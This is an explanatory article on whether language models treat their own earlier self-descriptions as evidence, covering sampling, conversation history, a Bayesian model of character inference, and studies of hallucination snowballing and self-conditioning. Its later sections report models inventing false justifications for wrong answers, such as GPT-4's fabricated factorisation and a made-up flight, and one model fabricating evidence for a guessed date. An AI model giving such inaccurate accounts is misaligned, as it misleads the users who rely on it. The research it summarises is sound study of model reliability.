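# Do language models treat their own earlier statements as evidence about themselves?

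## What a language model has to go on when it describes itself

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask these assistants what they are like, what they prefer, what they can do, and why they gave a particular answer. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, whether or not it is true.

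Suppose a user asks a model early in a conversation what it is like to work with, and it answers, among other things, that it dislikes conflict. Ten turns later, after some unrelated tasks, the user asks how it handles disagreement, and the model replies that it looks for common ground and lets small things go. The two answers are consistent, but they are weaker evidence of a single temperament than they would be from a new colleague, because the first answer was still part of the text the model was working from when it wrote the second.

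Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written in a conversation. The strong evidence for this concerns facts and opinions. For example, one false factual claim can lead to more, which researchers call hallucination snowballing. It is a separate question whether a model treats what it has said about itself as evidence of what it is like, so that one self-description shapes the next.

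### How a reply comes about

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Because sampling is random, the same question may get different answers at different times, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* points out.

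A model's answers to questions about itself can also vary from one run to the next. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, asked a small open assistant, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, 25 times whether it was conscious. It denied this 23 times and asserted it twice. When told to answer in one word without hedging, it denied it 15 times, asserted it 9 times, and gave one answer that fitted neither. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine the probability of each possible next word, were the same throughout. If a user got one of the two assertions, it would stay in the conversation, and the model would compute every later word from text that included it.

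That last point is literal. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the company's service as stateless, which means the programmer sends the full conversation again with each new message, including the model's own replies. (A beta feature lets the service hold the conversation for a few minutes between messages so that it needn't be resent, but the model still works from the same text.) All this earlier text is the conversation history. In some systems it also includes reasoning that the model wrote before it answered. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that this model can read such reasoning from several earlier Claude models.

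When the user asks about disagreement, the model receives the remark about disliking conflict as text marked as the assistant's, along with the cover letter and the holiday plan. The history doesn't record whether the remark was nearly certain when the model wrote it or an unlikely sample.

### What carries over to a new conversation

By default, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Talking to a model does not change its weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes deployed models as "largely static" and proposes a way for them to keep learning, so learning after deployment is still a research aim. When a new conversation contains none of the model's earlier answers, the model describes itself without access to them.

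Anyone who tries the experiment at home by opening a new chat in a consumer product may not get a fresh session. Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Most of what it keeps concerns the user (job, projects, preferred style), but on paid plans Claude can also search old chats, and a search could bring back its own earlier self-descriptions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* likewise lists past chats among the things ChatGPT may draw on. A Claude chat with memory switched off before the first message comes close to a fresh session, as does a temporary ChatGPT chat with the "Unpersonalized" option.

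Researchers can send a model a request with no earlier turns in it. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour, and in one part of the study they began the behavioural task in a new thread with no record of the questionnaire. They kept the temperature, random seed and system prompt the same. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and it can make a model consistent across sessions. If it includes an instruction to act as a peacemaker, the model will respond to conflict similarly in two new sessions, even with no earlier answer to draw on.

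### Why two self-reports may agree

When a language model describes itself, it can draw on dispositions that training has fixed in its weights and on text already in the conversation. Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with example dialogues and judgements about which of two replies is better, and it becomes an assistant with something like a manner of its own. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) observes that developers shape this manner deliberately and publish specifications of the personality they intend, but argues that the profiles found by measuring the models are largely an artifact of the measurement.

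Kocielnik and colleagues use the same division to explain why a self-report might match behaviour. Either a stable state of the model shapes both, or the match depends on the self-report still being in the model's context when it acts. Two self-reports could also match for a third reason, so any of the three could explain the matching answers about conflict that the user saw.

The model may have a stable disposition and report it accurately both times. For example, it may in fact back away from arguments, and each answer would have been much the same in a fresh session. Accuracy that holds across separate conversations and does not depend on what the model said before is self-knowledge.

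The agreement may instead come from a commitment effect, in which the model's own earlier answer changes a later one because it is in the conversation history. In a fresh session, the model might have replied that it tells users plainly when it thinks they are wrong. With its earlier answer "I dislike conflict" in the history, it writes something milder. One proposed mechanism is character inference, in which the model uses the history to work out what kind of speaker it is writing as, and continues as that speaker. *Don't Ask*, a paper on what models' numerical self-ratings measure, cites some evidence that history affects self-reports: personality measurements changed with the order of the questions and with the conversation history. But the history also includes the user's words, so these results don't show that the model's own answers caused the changes.

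The third possibility is a stock phrase, which the model learned in training and produces whenever a question of the right type comes up. Šekrst traced one such phrase, "as an AI language model", to its origin. It never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining collection of 383 billion tokens assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. In Dolma, a later collection, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant, the rate is about 2,664 per billion. Given the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have", the finished base model put the probability of "feelings" at 0.0013. After training on the dialogues, the probability was 0.25.

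A learned phrase could still be true, but in Šekrst's case it has little effect on the rest of what the model writes about itself. When asked for a diary entry as itself, the same assistant described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong, in 24 of 25 attempts. Šekrst adds that a large commercial model, with far more post-training behind its persona, might not do this. Larger models have a related problem, though. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that what models say about their own behaviour mostly describes AI assistants in general.

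Asking the second question in a fresh session removes the earlier answer and any commitment effect it had. But it doesn't distinguish a disposition from a stock phrase, because both are stored in the weights and will reappear in every new conversation. The causes can also act together. For example, a model with a real but mild tendency to avoid conflict may describe that tendency more strongly after mentioning it once.

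### Checking "I am patient"

If a model writes that 13 times 77 is 1,003, anyone can multiply the two numbers in seconds, get 1,001, and know that the statement is false without knowing anything about the model. Checking "I am patient" takes longer and requires testing the model. Someone has to decide which situations call for patience, put the model through enough of them to account for the randomness of sampling, and decide what counts as losing patience.

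Checking a model's description of itself against its behaviour takes a lot of work, as Blandfort and Pawar's test of whether models give way under pressure shows. For each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering academic fields, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked the model to predict that rate. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, predicted 0% for every subject, but the measured rates varied by subject. The comparison needed repeated samples for each subject, and across the study Blandfort and Pawar had to drop cases in which a model's behaviour was too noisy or varied too little to support a ranking.

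Even a clear mismatch between a model's self-report and its behavior can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compares the self-reports of 25 models with the advice they give in matching scenarios. It discusses a model that reports a tendency to recommend putting the other person's perspective first, but advises against doing so when the other person's opinion is objectively harmful. This advice does not refute the self-report, because a general tendency allows exceptions and this looks like a sensible one.

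Reports about inner states are even harder to check, because it is unclear what behaviour would settle them. Šekrst borrows a condition from the philosophy of testimony, that a report is evidence for a state only if the state helped produce the report. Someone who says it is raining normally says so partly because of the rain, but a recording of that sentence played on another day is no evidence about that day's weather. The test is whether the report would have differed if the state had been different and the prompt the same. Šekrst found no sign of such dependence in the models in the study, whether they asserted or denied being conscious.

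On a factual question, a researcher can show that an earlier error pulled a model away from an answer known to be right. For most self-reports, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a researcher can only measure how far a second answer shifts when the first one changes.

### Measuring the shift

To test whether a model's first answer influences its second, researchers write the first answer themselves and place it in the model's own turn. This is called an inserted answer, or prefill. Agreement between answers in ordinary conversations isn't enough to show influence, because whatever led the model to its first answer (the system prompt, the user's tone, a disposition) may also have led it to the second. Repeating one conversation until the model gives its rarer answer by chance is impractical, since that may happen twice in 25 tries.

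Inserting answers into a model's earlier turns requires no special access. Anthropic's guide for programmers states that earlier turns in a conversation can be synthetic rather than written by Claude. The guide also shows a narrower technique, starting a reply for the model to finish. Given a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and the opening words "The answer is (", Claude supplies the letter C. Some newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, reject replies begun this way, so researchers have to use complete earlier turns with them. In every version of the method, an inserted answer may be something the model would hardly ever have written, and the model may respond to it differently than it would to its own words.

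The shift is usually expressed in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to its alternative's. In an invented example, a model asked "Do you avoid disagreements?" gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. When the conversation also contains the model's earlier statement that it dislikes conflict, "yes" rises to 80%. The odds are then 4 to 1 and the log-odds about 1.39, so the commitment effect is the difference, 0.98. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely, and negative values mean that "no" is more likely. Log-odds are useful because changes near the extremes are easy to miss in percentages. A move from 98% to 99% halves the chance of a "no", and in log-odds it is a bigger step (0.70) than a move from 50% to 60% (0.41).

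The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the two conversations match. If one of them has ten extra turns about a cover letter, those turns may account for part of the difference. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, compares conversations that differ in exactly one token. A model gets the question "Is chess a sport?", with either "Yes" or "No" inserted as its reply, and then a different question, such as whether chess is physically demanding. Instead of sampling hundreds of replies, Armstrong reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to the second question directly and subtracts the log-odds after "No" from the log-odds after "Yes". He calls the result the coupling. It compares one earlier answer with its opposite, whereas the example about disagreements compared an earlier answer with none.

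Armstrong asks about activities, foods, animals and social groups, and in the main version of the experiment the model answers as a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey. His results therefore apply to self-reports only by analogy. The procedure would need little change to test self-reports directly, with "Do you dislike conflict?" replacing the question about sport.

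## When an earlier self-description is evidence: the probability argument

Suppose that answering "yes" to "Do you dislike conflict?" makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to "Do you let small disagreements go?" Character inference would explain this if the model spreads its probability over several kinds of speaker, and what the assistant has already written shifts that probability towards the speakers likely to have written it.

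Bayes' rule determines how much an answer changes the probability of each character. A character's probability after the answer is proportional to its probability before the answer (the prior) multiplied by the probability that such a character would give that answer.

### Two characters and two questions

A hypothetical model could be writing as either of two characters. Character A avoids conflict, has a prior probability of 0.6, and says "yes" to each of the two questions with probability 0.8. Character B enjoys an argument, has a prior probability of 0.4, and says "yes" to each with probability 0.2. For both characters, the first answer does not affect the second.

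In a fresh session the model says "yes" to the first question with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Character A accounts for 0.48 of that 0.56, so after a "yes" the probability of A is 0.48 / 0.56, or 0.857. The probability of a second "yes" is then 0.857 × 0.8 + 0.143 × 0.2 = 0.714. After a "no", the probability of A is 0.12 / 0.44, or 0.273, and the probability of a "yes" to the second question is 0.364.

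| | Fresh session | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of character A | 0.600 | 0.857 | 0.273 |
| Probability of "yes" to the second question | 0.560 | 0.714 | 0.364 |
| Log-odds of that "yes" | 0.24 | 0.92 | −0.56 |

The coupling is the difference between the last two log-odds, about 1.48.

Within one conversation, two yeses have probability 0.56 × 0.714 = 0.40 and two noes have probability 0.44 × 0.636 = 0.28, so the two answers agree 68% of the time. A second model that is always character A gives two yeses with probability 0.64 and two noes with probability 0.04, so its answers also agree 68% of the time. The figures match exactly because A and B are mirror images, so each agrees with itself 68% of the time. Someone who saw only the rate of agreement could not tell the model with a settled character from the one that picks up a character as it goes along.

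Asking each question in a new conversation distinguishes the two models. The two-character model then starts from its prior both times, so its answers agree with probability 0.56² + 0.44², or 51%. The answers of the model that is always A still agree 68% of the time. Consistency within a conversation therefore cannot by itself show self-knowledge. Inserting an answer also distinguishes the models. The model that is always A says "yes" to the second question 80% of the time whatever the researcher has written in its first turn, so its coupling is zero.

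### Do models update in this way?

The example assumes that post-training leaves a model with more than one possible character. If it left only one, with a prior of 1, no answer could shift that probability. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how several characters could remain. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a wide range of speakers. Post-training then works like evidence, because each example reply raises the weight of the assistant characters who would have given it and lowers the weight of the rest. A spread of characters remains, and the earlier text of a conversation narrows it further. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the idea is original, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. *The Assistant Axis*, a paper on the default character of chat models, supports the assumption. It concludes that post-training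 steers models towards one region of possible characters but "only loosely tethers them to it".

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested self-reports directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They studied in-context learning, in which examples in a model's input change its answers while its weights stay fixed. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, "Is the following statement something you would say?" and measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Before the question, they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges of the same form, in which the assistant's answers all fitted one character, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. These answers are inserted self-reports, in the terms used here.

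Bigelow and colleagues' formula is Bayes' rule in log-odds, so the log-odds of the character equal its prior log-odds plus the evidence from the earlier answers. In the two-character example, a "yes" is four times as likely from A as from B, so each "yes" adds the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds of A. If A has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, its probability is 6% after three yeses, 20% after four, 51% after five and 80% after six. Bigelow and colleagues found S-shaped curves like this, where the probability stays low at first and then rises steeply within a few answers. Their fitted formula also predicted the model's answers in conditions left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98 averaged over five characters.

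The model could not have matched the character just by repeating whichever word it had used most, because the answer that suited the character was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half.

The fit is less decisive than 0.98 sounds. The formula has four adjustable numbers, one of which makes each further answer count for less than the one before, whereas every answer counts equally in the two-character example. Such a discount may make sense when the answers reveal overlapping information, but Bigelow and colleagues took it from earlier observations of how models learn from long prompts. The conditions they left out of the fit differed in how hard they had pushed the model's internal activity towards the character, not in the character itself. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. The evidence was often dozens of unanimous answers supplied by the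 researchers, which is very different from a single remark that a model made about itself.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the probabilities inside the network. They first trained small networks on sequences such as rolls of three biased dice, where the correct probability of each die can be calculated, and found internal weights that closely tracked it. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first-person statements from one of three characters, followed by a cue for another statement "about myself". The internal weight on the right character rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. Yan and colleagues call this part of their evidence qualitative, because there is no correct probability for the characters to compare the weights with. The statements were also presented as a list and were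 not marked as the model's own earlier turns.

For a smaller observation in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model play a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and asked each a personal question, what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. G. then fed each full reply back to the model under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt and measured each token's surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the matching role prompt, but much of the gap had closed by token 80. G. speculates that the model was shifting its probability from the assistant to the role. Adapting to the role's vocabulary, such as the pirate's, would also narrow the gap.

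### Two checks on coherent updating

If a model starts with a fixed probability distribution over characters and updates it by Bayes' rule, its answers must satisfy two equalities. A researcher can check both without knowing what the characters are.

In the first check, the model answers the first question itself many times, and we average its second answers. In the example, the average is 0.56 × 0.714 + 0.44 × 0.364 = 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56, the same as in a fresh session. This holds for any number of characters, because a "yes" raises the probability of some characters and a "no" lowers it, and the two changes cancel when weighted by how often each answer occurs.

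The weights have to be the model's own answer frequencies. A researcher who inserts "yes" and "no" equally often gets an average of 0.539 in the example and might wrongly report a failure. The first question must also give the model no evidence by itself. A model asked "Are you secretly cruel?" can infer something about the conversation before it answers, so its second answer could shift on average even if it updates coherently.

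The second check applies to exchangeable questions, whose order carries no information. The probability of answering "yes" to the question about conflict and "no" to the question about small disagreements should be the same whichever question comes first. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 either way, because swapping the questions only reorders the multiplication.

Both checks come from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They call the first the martingale property, after the term in probability theory for a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. They call a violation of this property an "introspective hallucination", because the model has changed its predictions by querying itself. In one experiment, they showed models 50 simulated coin flips, let them generate more, and tested whether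 the average drifted. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more frequent with 100 more flips, and most models clearly failed even on a short run when the data were draws from a bell curve. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The experiments tested models from 2023 and earlier on coin flips and other simulated draws, so the result applies to self-reports only by analogy. The short runs are more relevant here because a conversation seldom contains a hundred self-descriptions. On the coin flips, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse than the largest GPT-3, which Falck and colleagues think may be due to post-training. If so, chat assistants may be worse at coherent updating than the base models they were trained from.

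### Copying, and a habit of consistency

Passing the first check is weak evidence for character inference, because a model that only copies its earlier answer can pass it too. Suppose the model repeats its first answer with probability r and otherwise answers as it would in a fresh session. In the two-character example, r = 0.35 makes the probability of a second "yes" 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.56, about 0.714, after a "yes" and 0.65 × 0.56, about 0.364, after a "no". Copying therefore reproduces every answer probability in the example, including the coupling, without any characters, and it also passes the order check.

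The match depends on both questions having the same fresh-session rate. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) proves that repetition of this kind shifts the average second answer by r times the difference between the two rates, and that it always satisfies a formal test of question order borrowed from human surveys. So a better test pairs a question the model usually affirms with one it usually denies. If A says "yes" to the second question half the time and B one time in ten, the fresh-session rate is 34%. The average second answer then stays at 34% under character inference but rises to about 42% under copying with r = 0.35.

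The test only works, though, if the model puts some real probability on more than one answer. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer in every condition, whether it passes has little to do with updating. The open model that Kang tested concentrated its probability this way for most pairs of questions.

A third explanation is that models learn in training not to contradict themselves. A model may follow that rule without working out anything about its character. Developers do train models for consistency. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a measure in which a second model reads the conversation and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that conflict with the newest one. The second model gets no description of the speaker's background, so a reply can score perfectly even if it agrees with an earlier line that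 was out of character. A model rewarded on such a measure would learn to match its own earlier turns whether or not they were accurate.

The explanations make different predictions when the researcher changes the second question or the label on the first answer. The table lists them for a first answer of "yes" to "Do you dislike conflict?".

| Change | Character inference | Copying | Habit of consistency |
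|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question, answer still yes or no | More "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| Reworded question, answer in different words | Shift remains | Shift disappears | Shift remains |
| Reverse-scored question ("Do you enjoy a heated argument?") | Less "yes" | More "yes" | Less "yes" |
| Different trait that often goes with the first | Shift towards the usual pairing | More "yes" | Little or no shift |
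| Earlier answer credited to another speaker | Shift shrinks | Shift remains | Shift disappears |

Reverse-scored questions best distinguish copying from character inference. If A says "yes" to the question about heated arguments with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, character inference gives a coupling of −1.48, while copying with r = 0.35 gives +1.48.

Some question pairs in Armstrong's study had negative couplings, which plain copying cannot produce, but none of those pairs asked for self-reports. Armstrong also found that changing only the system prompt reversed how one model used the earlier answer. Character inference doesn't easily explain this either. A new system prompt should change which speakers are likely, but it is hard to see why it would change which opinions go together.

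Character inference is harder to distinguish from a habit of consistency, since both predict that "yes" becomes less likely on a reverse-scored question. The haggling question in the fourth row of the table helps. Someone who dislikes conflict may well also dislike haggling, but could enjoy it without contradiction. Character inference therefore predicts a shift in the answer, and a habit of consistency does not.

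Crediting the answer to someone else, the method used to test for the ownership effect, mainly distinguishes copying from the other two explanations. Under character inference, the shift should shrink more when the answer is credited to a stranger than to an earlier session of the same model, whose answers are much better evidence about the present speaker. A long self-description in the model's own style may still count as its own, whoever is credited. The model that G. tested gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own one-sentence summaries, and close to zero for summaries by people. Short answers make a cleaner test because a bare "yes" has no recognisable style.

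### When a model's own words are evidence

Whether a model *should* update on what it has said about itself is a separate question from whether it does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it shouldn't. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model sees the expert open box 1, it can correctly infer that the prize is there. Then the model has to choose without the expert's knowledge, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice the way it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, even though the correct probability is still one half.

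When a model treats its own guess as evidence, it makes an error that Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion. They propose treating the model's outputs as interventions, meaning events that can have effects but reveal nothing about their supposed causes. They simulated a gambling task with five options. In the three runs they show, an imitator that treated its past choices as evidence settled on a wrong option twice, while one that treated them as interventions came to favour the best option every time. They add that a language model will make the same error if it doesn't distinguish its own words from other people's, although the harm is small when the rest of the text is informative. If a system prompt described the assistant's character in detail, the assistant's own remarks would add little to what the model infers about that character.

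Suppose a model says that it stands firm when users push back. Before it answers, its weights already fix both how often it gives way and how likely it is to say "I stand firm". Random sampling then determines which answer comes out. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) makes the same point about factual questions: when one prompt leads sometimes to a true answer and sometimes to a false one, the two runs are identical up to the first token that the model generates. Likewise, the model has the same tendencies whether a run opens with "I stand firm" or "I tend to give way". A user who has never tested the model can learn something from the answer, because the probability of that answer may depend on those tendencies. But the model gains no information from the draw that it didn't have when it computed the probability.

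Other self-descriptions create the fact they describe. If a model says that its favourite colour is green, it may have had no favourite before, but it has one for the rest of the conversation. Similarly, an author makes it true that a character hates crowds by writing it. Ortega and colleagues allow for this. If the prize had gone into whichever box the model picked, the choice would have determined where the prize was, and certainty would be correct. This can happen with statements about taste, tone or what the assistant will do next, but not with statements about its abilities.

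Updating is also justified because it makes the text coherent. Sampling one answer at a time and updating after each gives exactly the same distribution of conversations as picking a character at the start and keeping it throughout. In the two-character example, both procedures give two yeses 40% of the time. Without updating, the character would be drawn again for each answer, and agreement within a conversation would drop to 51%. In most of the text that models learn from, one person wrote all of a given speaker's lines, so a model that predicts such text well has to keep the character consistent. The update is correct as a prediction of what this speaker will say next, but it is a mistake for anyone, including the model, to treat it as a discovery about what the model was like beforehand.

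Even where updating is reasonable, a model can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the model in the example answers "yes" to the question about conflict, and the user then asks it to summarize what it has said about itself. It writes that it dislikes conflict. Either character would write that sentence, so it carries no new information, and the probability of A should stay at 0.857. If the model treats the summary as a second, independent "yes", the probability of A rises to 0.96, and the chance of a "yes" to the next question rises from 0.714 to 0.776. Further restatements, counted the same way, would raise both probabilities again.

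Something similar seems to happen when models reason at length. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model rate, from 0 to 1, the belief that a model expressed at the start of its reasoning and again at the end. They then tested whether the starting belief predicted the change, which it should not do if the model updates coherently. They found that it widely did across forecasting questions, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, with beliefs tending to move further in the direction they already leaned. Errors in the first rating are an unlikely explanation, because they would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Where the true outcome was known, a stronger tendency of this kind went with less accurate answers. The study did not cover self-descriptions, but a model that reasons about what it is like before answering also rereads its own first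 guess while reasoning.

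## Experiments on factual answers: errors that lead to more errors

The clearest evidence that a model's own words change what it writes next comes from experiments using questions with known answers, such as sums and flight routes. Researchers can tell when the model makes a mistake, then ask about the same point in a fresh session to check whether it can answer correctly. None of these experiments asked a model to describe itself, so they apply to self-reports only by analogy.

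### A wrong first word

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of the time on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The last set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another, which it never did. To justify a wrong answer, a model would have to make a specific false claim: a factorisation, a senator's name, or a flight that wasn't on the list.

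Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model would struggle to answer immediately. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and tracing a route or testing whether a large number is prime takes several steps. Even so, GPT-4 began its answer with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98% of the time. Averaged over the three sets of questions, ChatGPT was wrong on 60% and GPT-4 on 83%, and both models gave a justification for every wrong answer.

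When asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. The number is prime, so after writing "No" the model could only invent factors or contradict its answer. Yet when asked separately, GPT-4 denied that 13 was a factor of 9,677.

In new sessions like this, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues count only these recognised claims as snowballed errors, because the rest may come from ignorance. For example, GPT-4 wrote that Senator Willis Smith had gone to Dartmouth, and repeated it when they checked. ChatGPT's 67% is an average, and its rate ranged from 97% on questions about flights to 37% on questions about primes.

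The divisibility check used only primes, so the right answer to every question like "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?" was "no". A model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without checking anything. GPT-4 may have had this tendency, since it had just denied that 374 of the 500 primes were prime. The test couldn't show whether it would also recognise a true factor.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model could reject in a new session. Reasoning gives a model more chances to make a false claim and then stick to it. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were two, and then made up a third flight.

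Both models are long out of date, but newer work supports the idea that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines 18 models at the point where they commit to a short answer. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the right answer still had a real chance of being chosen at that point, and this share was higher for larger models.

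### Errors in a long history

In a long conversation, a model rereads dozens of its earlier answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of the first group tested, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

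Accuracy on single turns also fell as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text could explain this, so Sinha and colleagues filled the model's earlier turns with answers they supplied, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

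A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. For example, if the true total was 40, the total in the history was 47, and the next word was worth 12, an answer of 59 counted as correct. The extra errors were therefore new mistakes, and copying can't easily explain them because each turn requires a different number. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning and to findings that a model's personality drifts over a conversation. They suggest that the drift here is towards a personality that makes errors. This is close to character inference, though a model could also learn from a run of bad examples without representing any character.

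Old mistakes also carry forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the smaller Qwen3-8B number the records in a 400-step ledger, and it never miscounted in 20 runs. In a follow-up, Serval raised the count in one of the model's earlier lines by 10, and the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs. The model evidently relied on the number in the text, which is a sensible way to count as long as the text is right.

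Larger models handled long histories better but still showed self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues tested models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy at turn 100 was near-perfect when the history contained no errors, but it dropped steadily as the researchers added errors to the history.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found something similar within single long answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the eight-billion-parameter version, the ratio was 1.71, although that model made fewer unsupported claims overall. Unsupported claims might cluster because some topics are harder. To test whether earlier unsupported claims cause later ones, Chakrabarti made the models less likely, as they wrote, to choose tokens on which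 they disagreed unusually with a stronger model. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, but some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, since that model guided the intervention.

Whether errors build on each other can also depend on the instructions. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models play a controller when the history contains their own earlier replies and when it contains the real controller's. With light instructions, the choice of history made no difference. With one overloaded set of instructions, each bare acknowledgement made the next more likely. In one dialogue, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff, which it produced correctly when the history contained the real controller's replies.

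Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn dialogues in which the model had to track a changing state. Accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns with the full history, but held up when a verified summary of the state replaced the history. The summary both removed the model's errors and supplied the correct state, so either could explain the difference.

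### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning was largely absent in models that reason before answering. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before each reply, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers. They suggest two causes. The first is that these models learn partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at the task and not just a likely continuation of the text. The second is that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the history, which may weaken the influence of those turns.

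Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up space and introduced new errors. Keeping only the last few turns of the history worked better, but this is only possible in tasks that don't depend on anything older.

Reasoning can also lead a model to answer with a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which was asked when a researcher had received an honour. The model declined to answer after a little reasoning, but with more reasoning it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure it's 2005", made up supporting evidence, and gave the wrong answer.

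The answer may also shape the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers pushed the internal activity of small models from "no" towards "yes" and read the resulting explanations. One model was asked whether Ada could have won a golf tournament in which Mel finished above her. It wrote that since Mel finished above Ada, Ada finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada could have won.

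### The same error in the model's turn and in the user's

Sinha and colleagues placed all the errors in the model's own turns, so their experiment can't show whether it mattered whose errors they were. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, places the same error either at the start of the model's reply or in the user's message. One such error is "The answer is 3" after the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" The model then continues, and Tsui measures how often it reaches the right final answer.

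Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of the errors in its own turn, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average blind spot over all the questions was 64.5%. The table gives the average share of correct final answers for those 14 models.

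| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| 1,313 school mathematics problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
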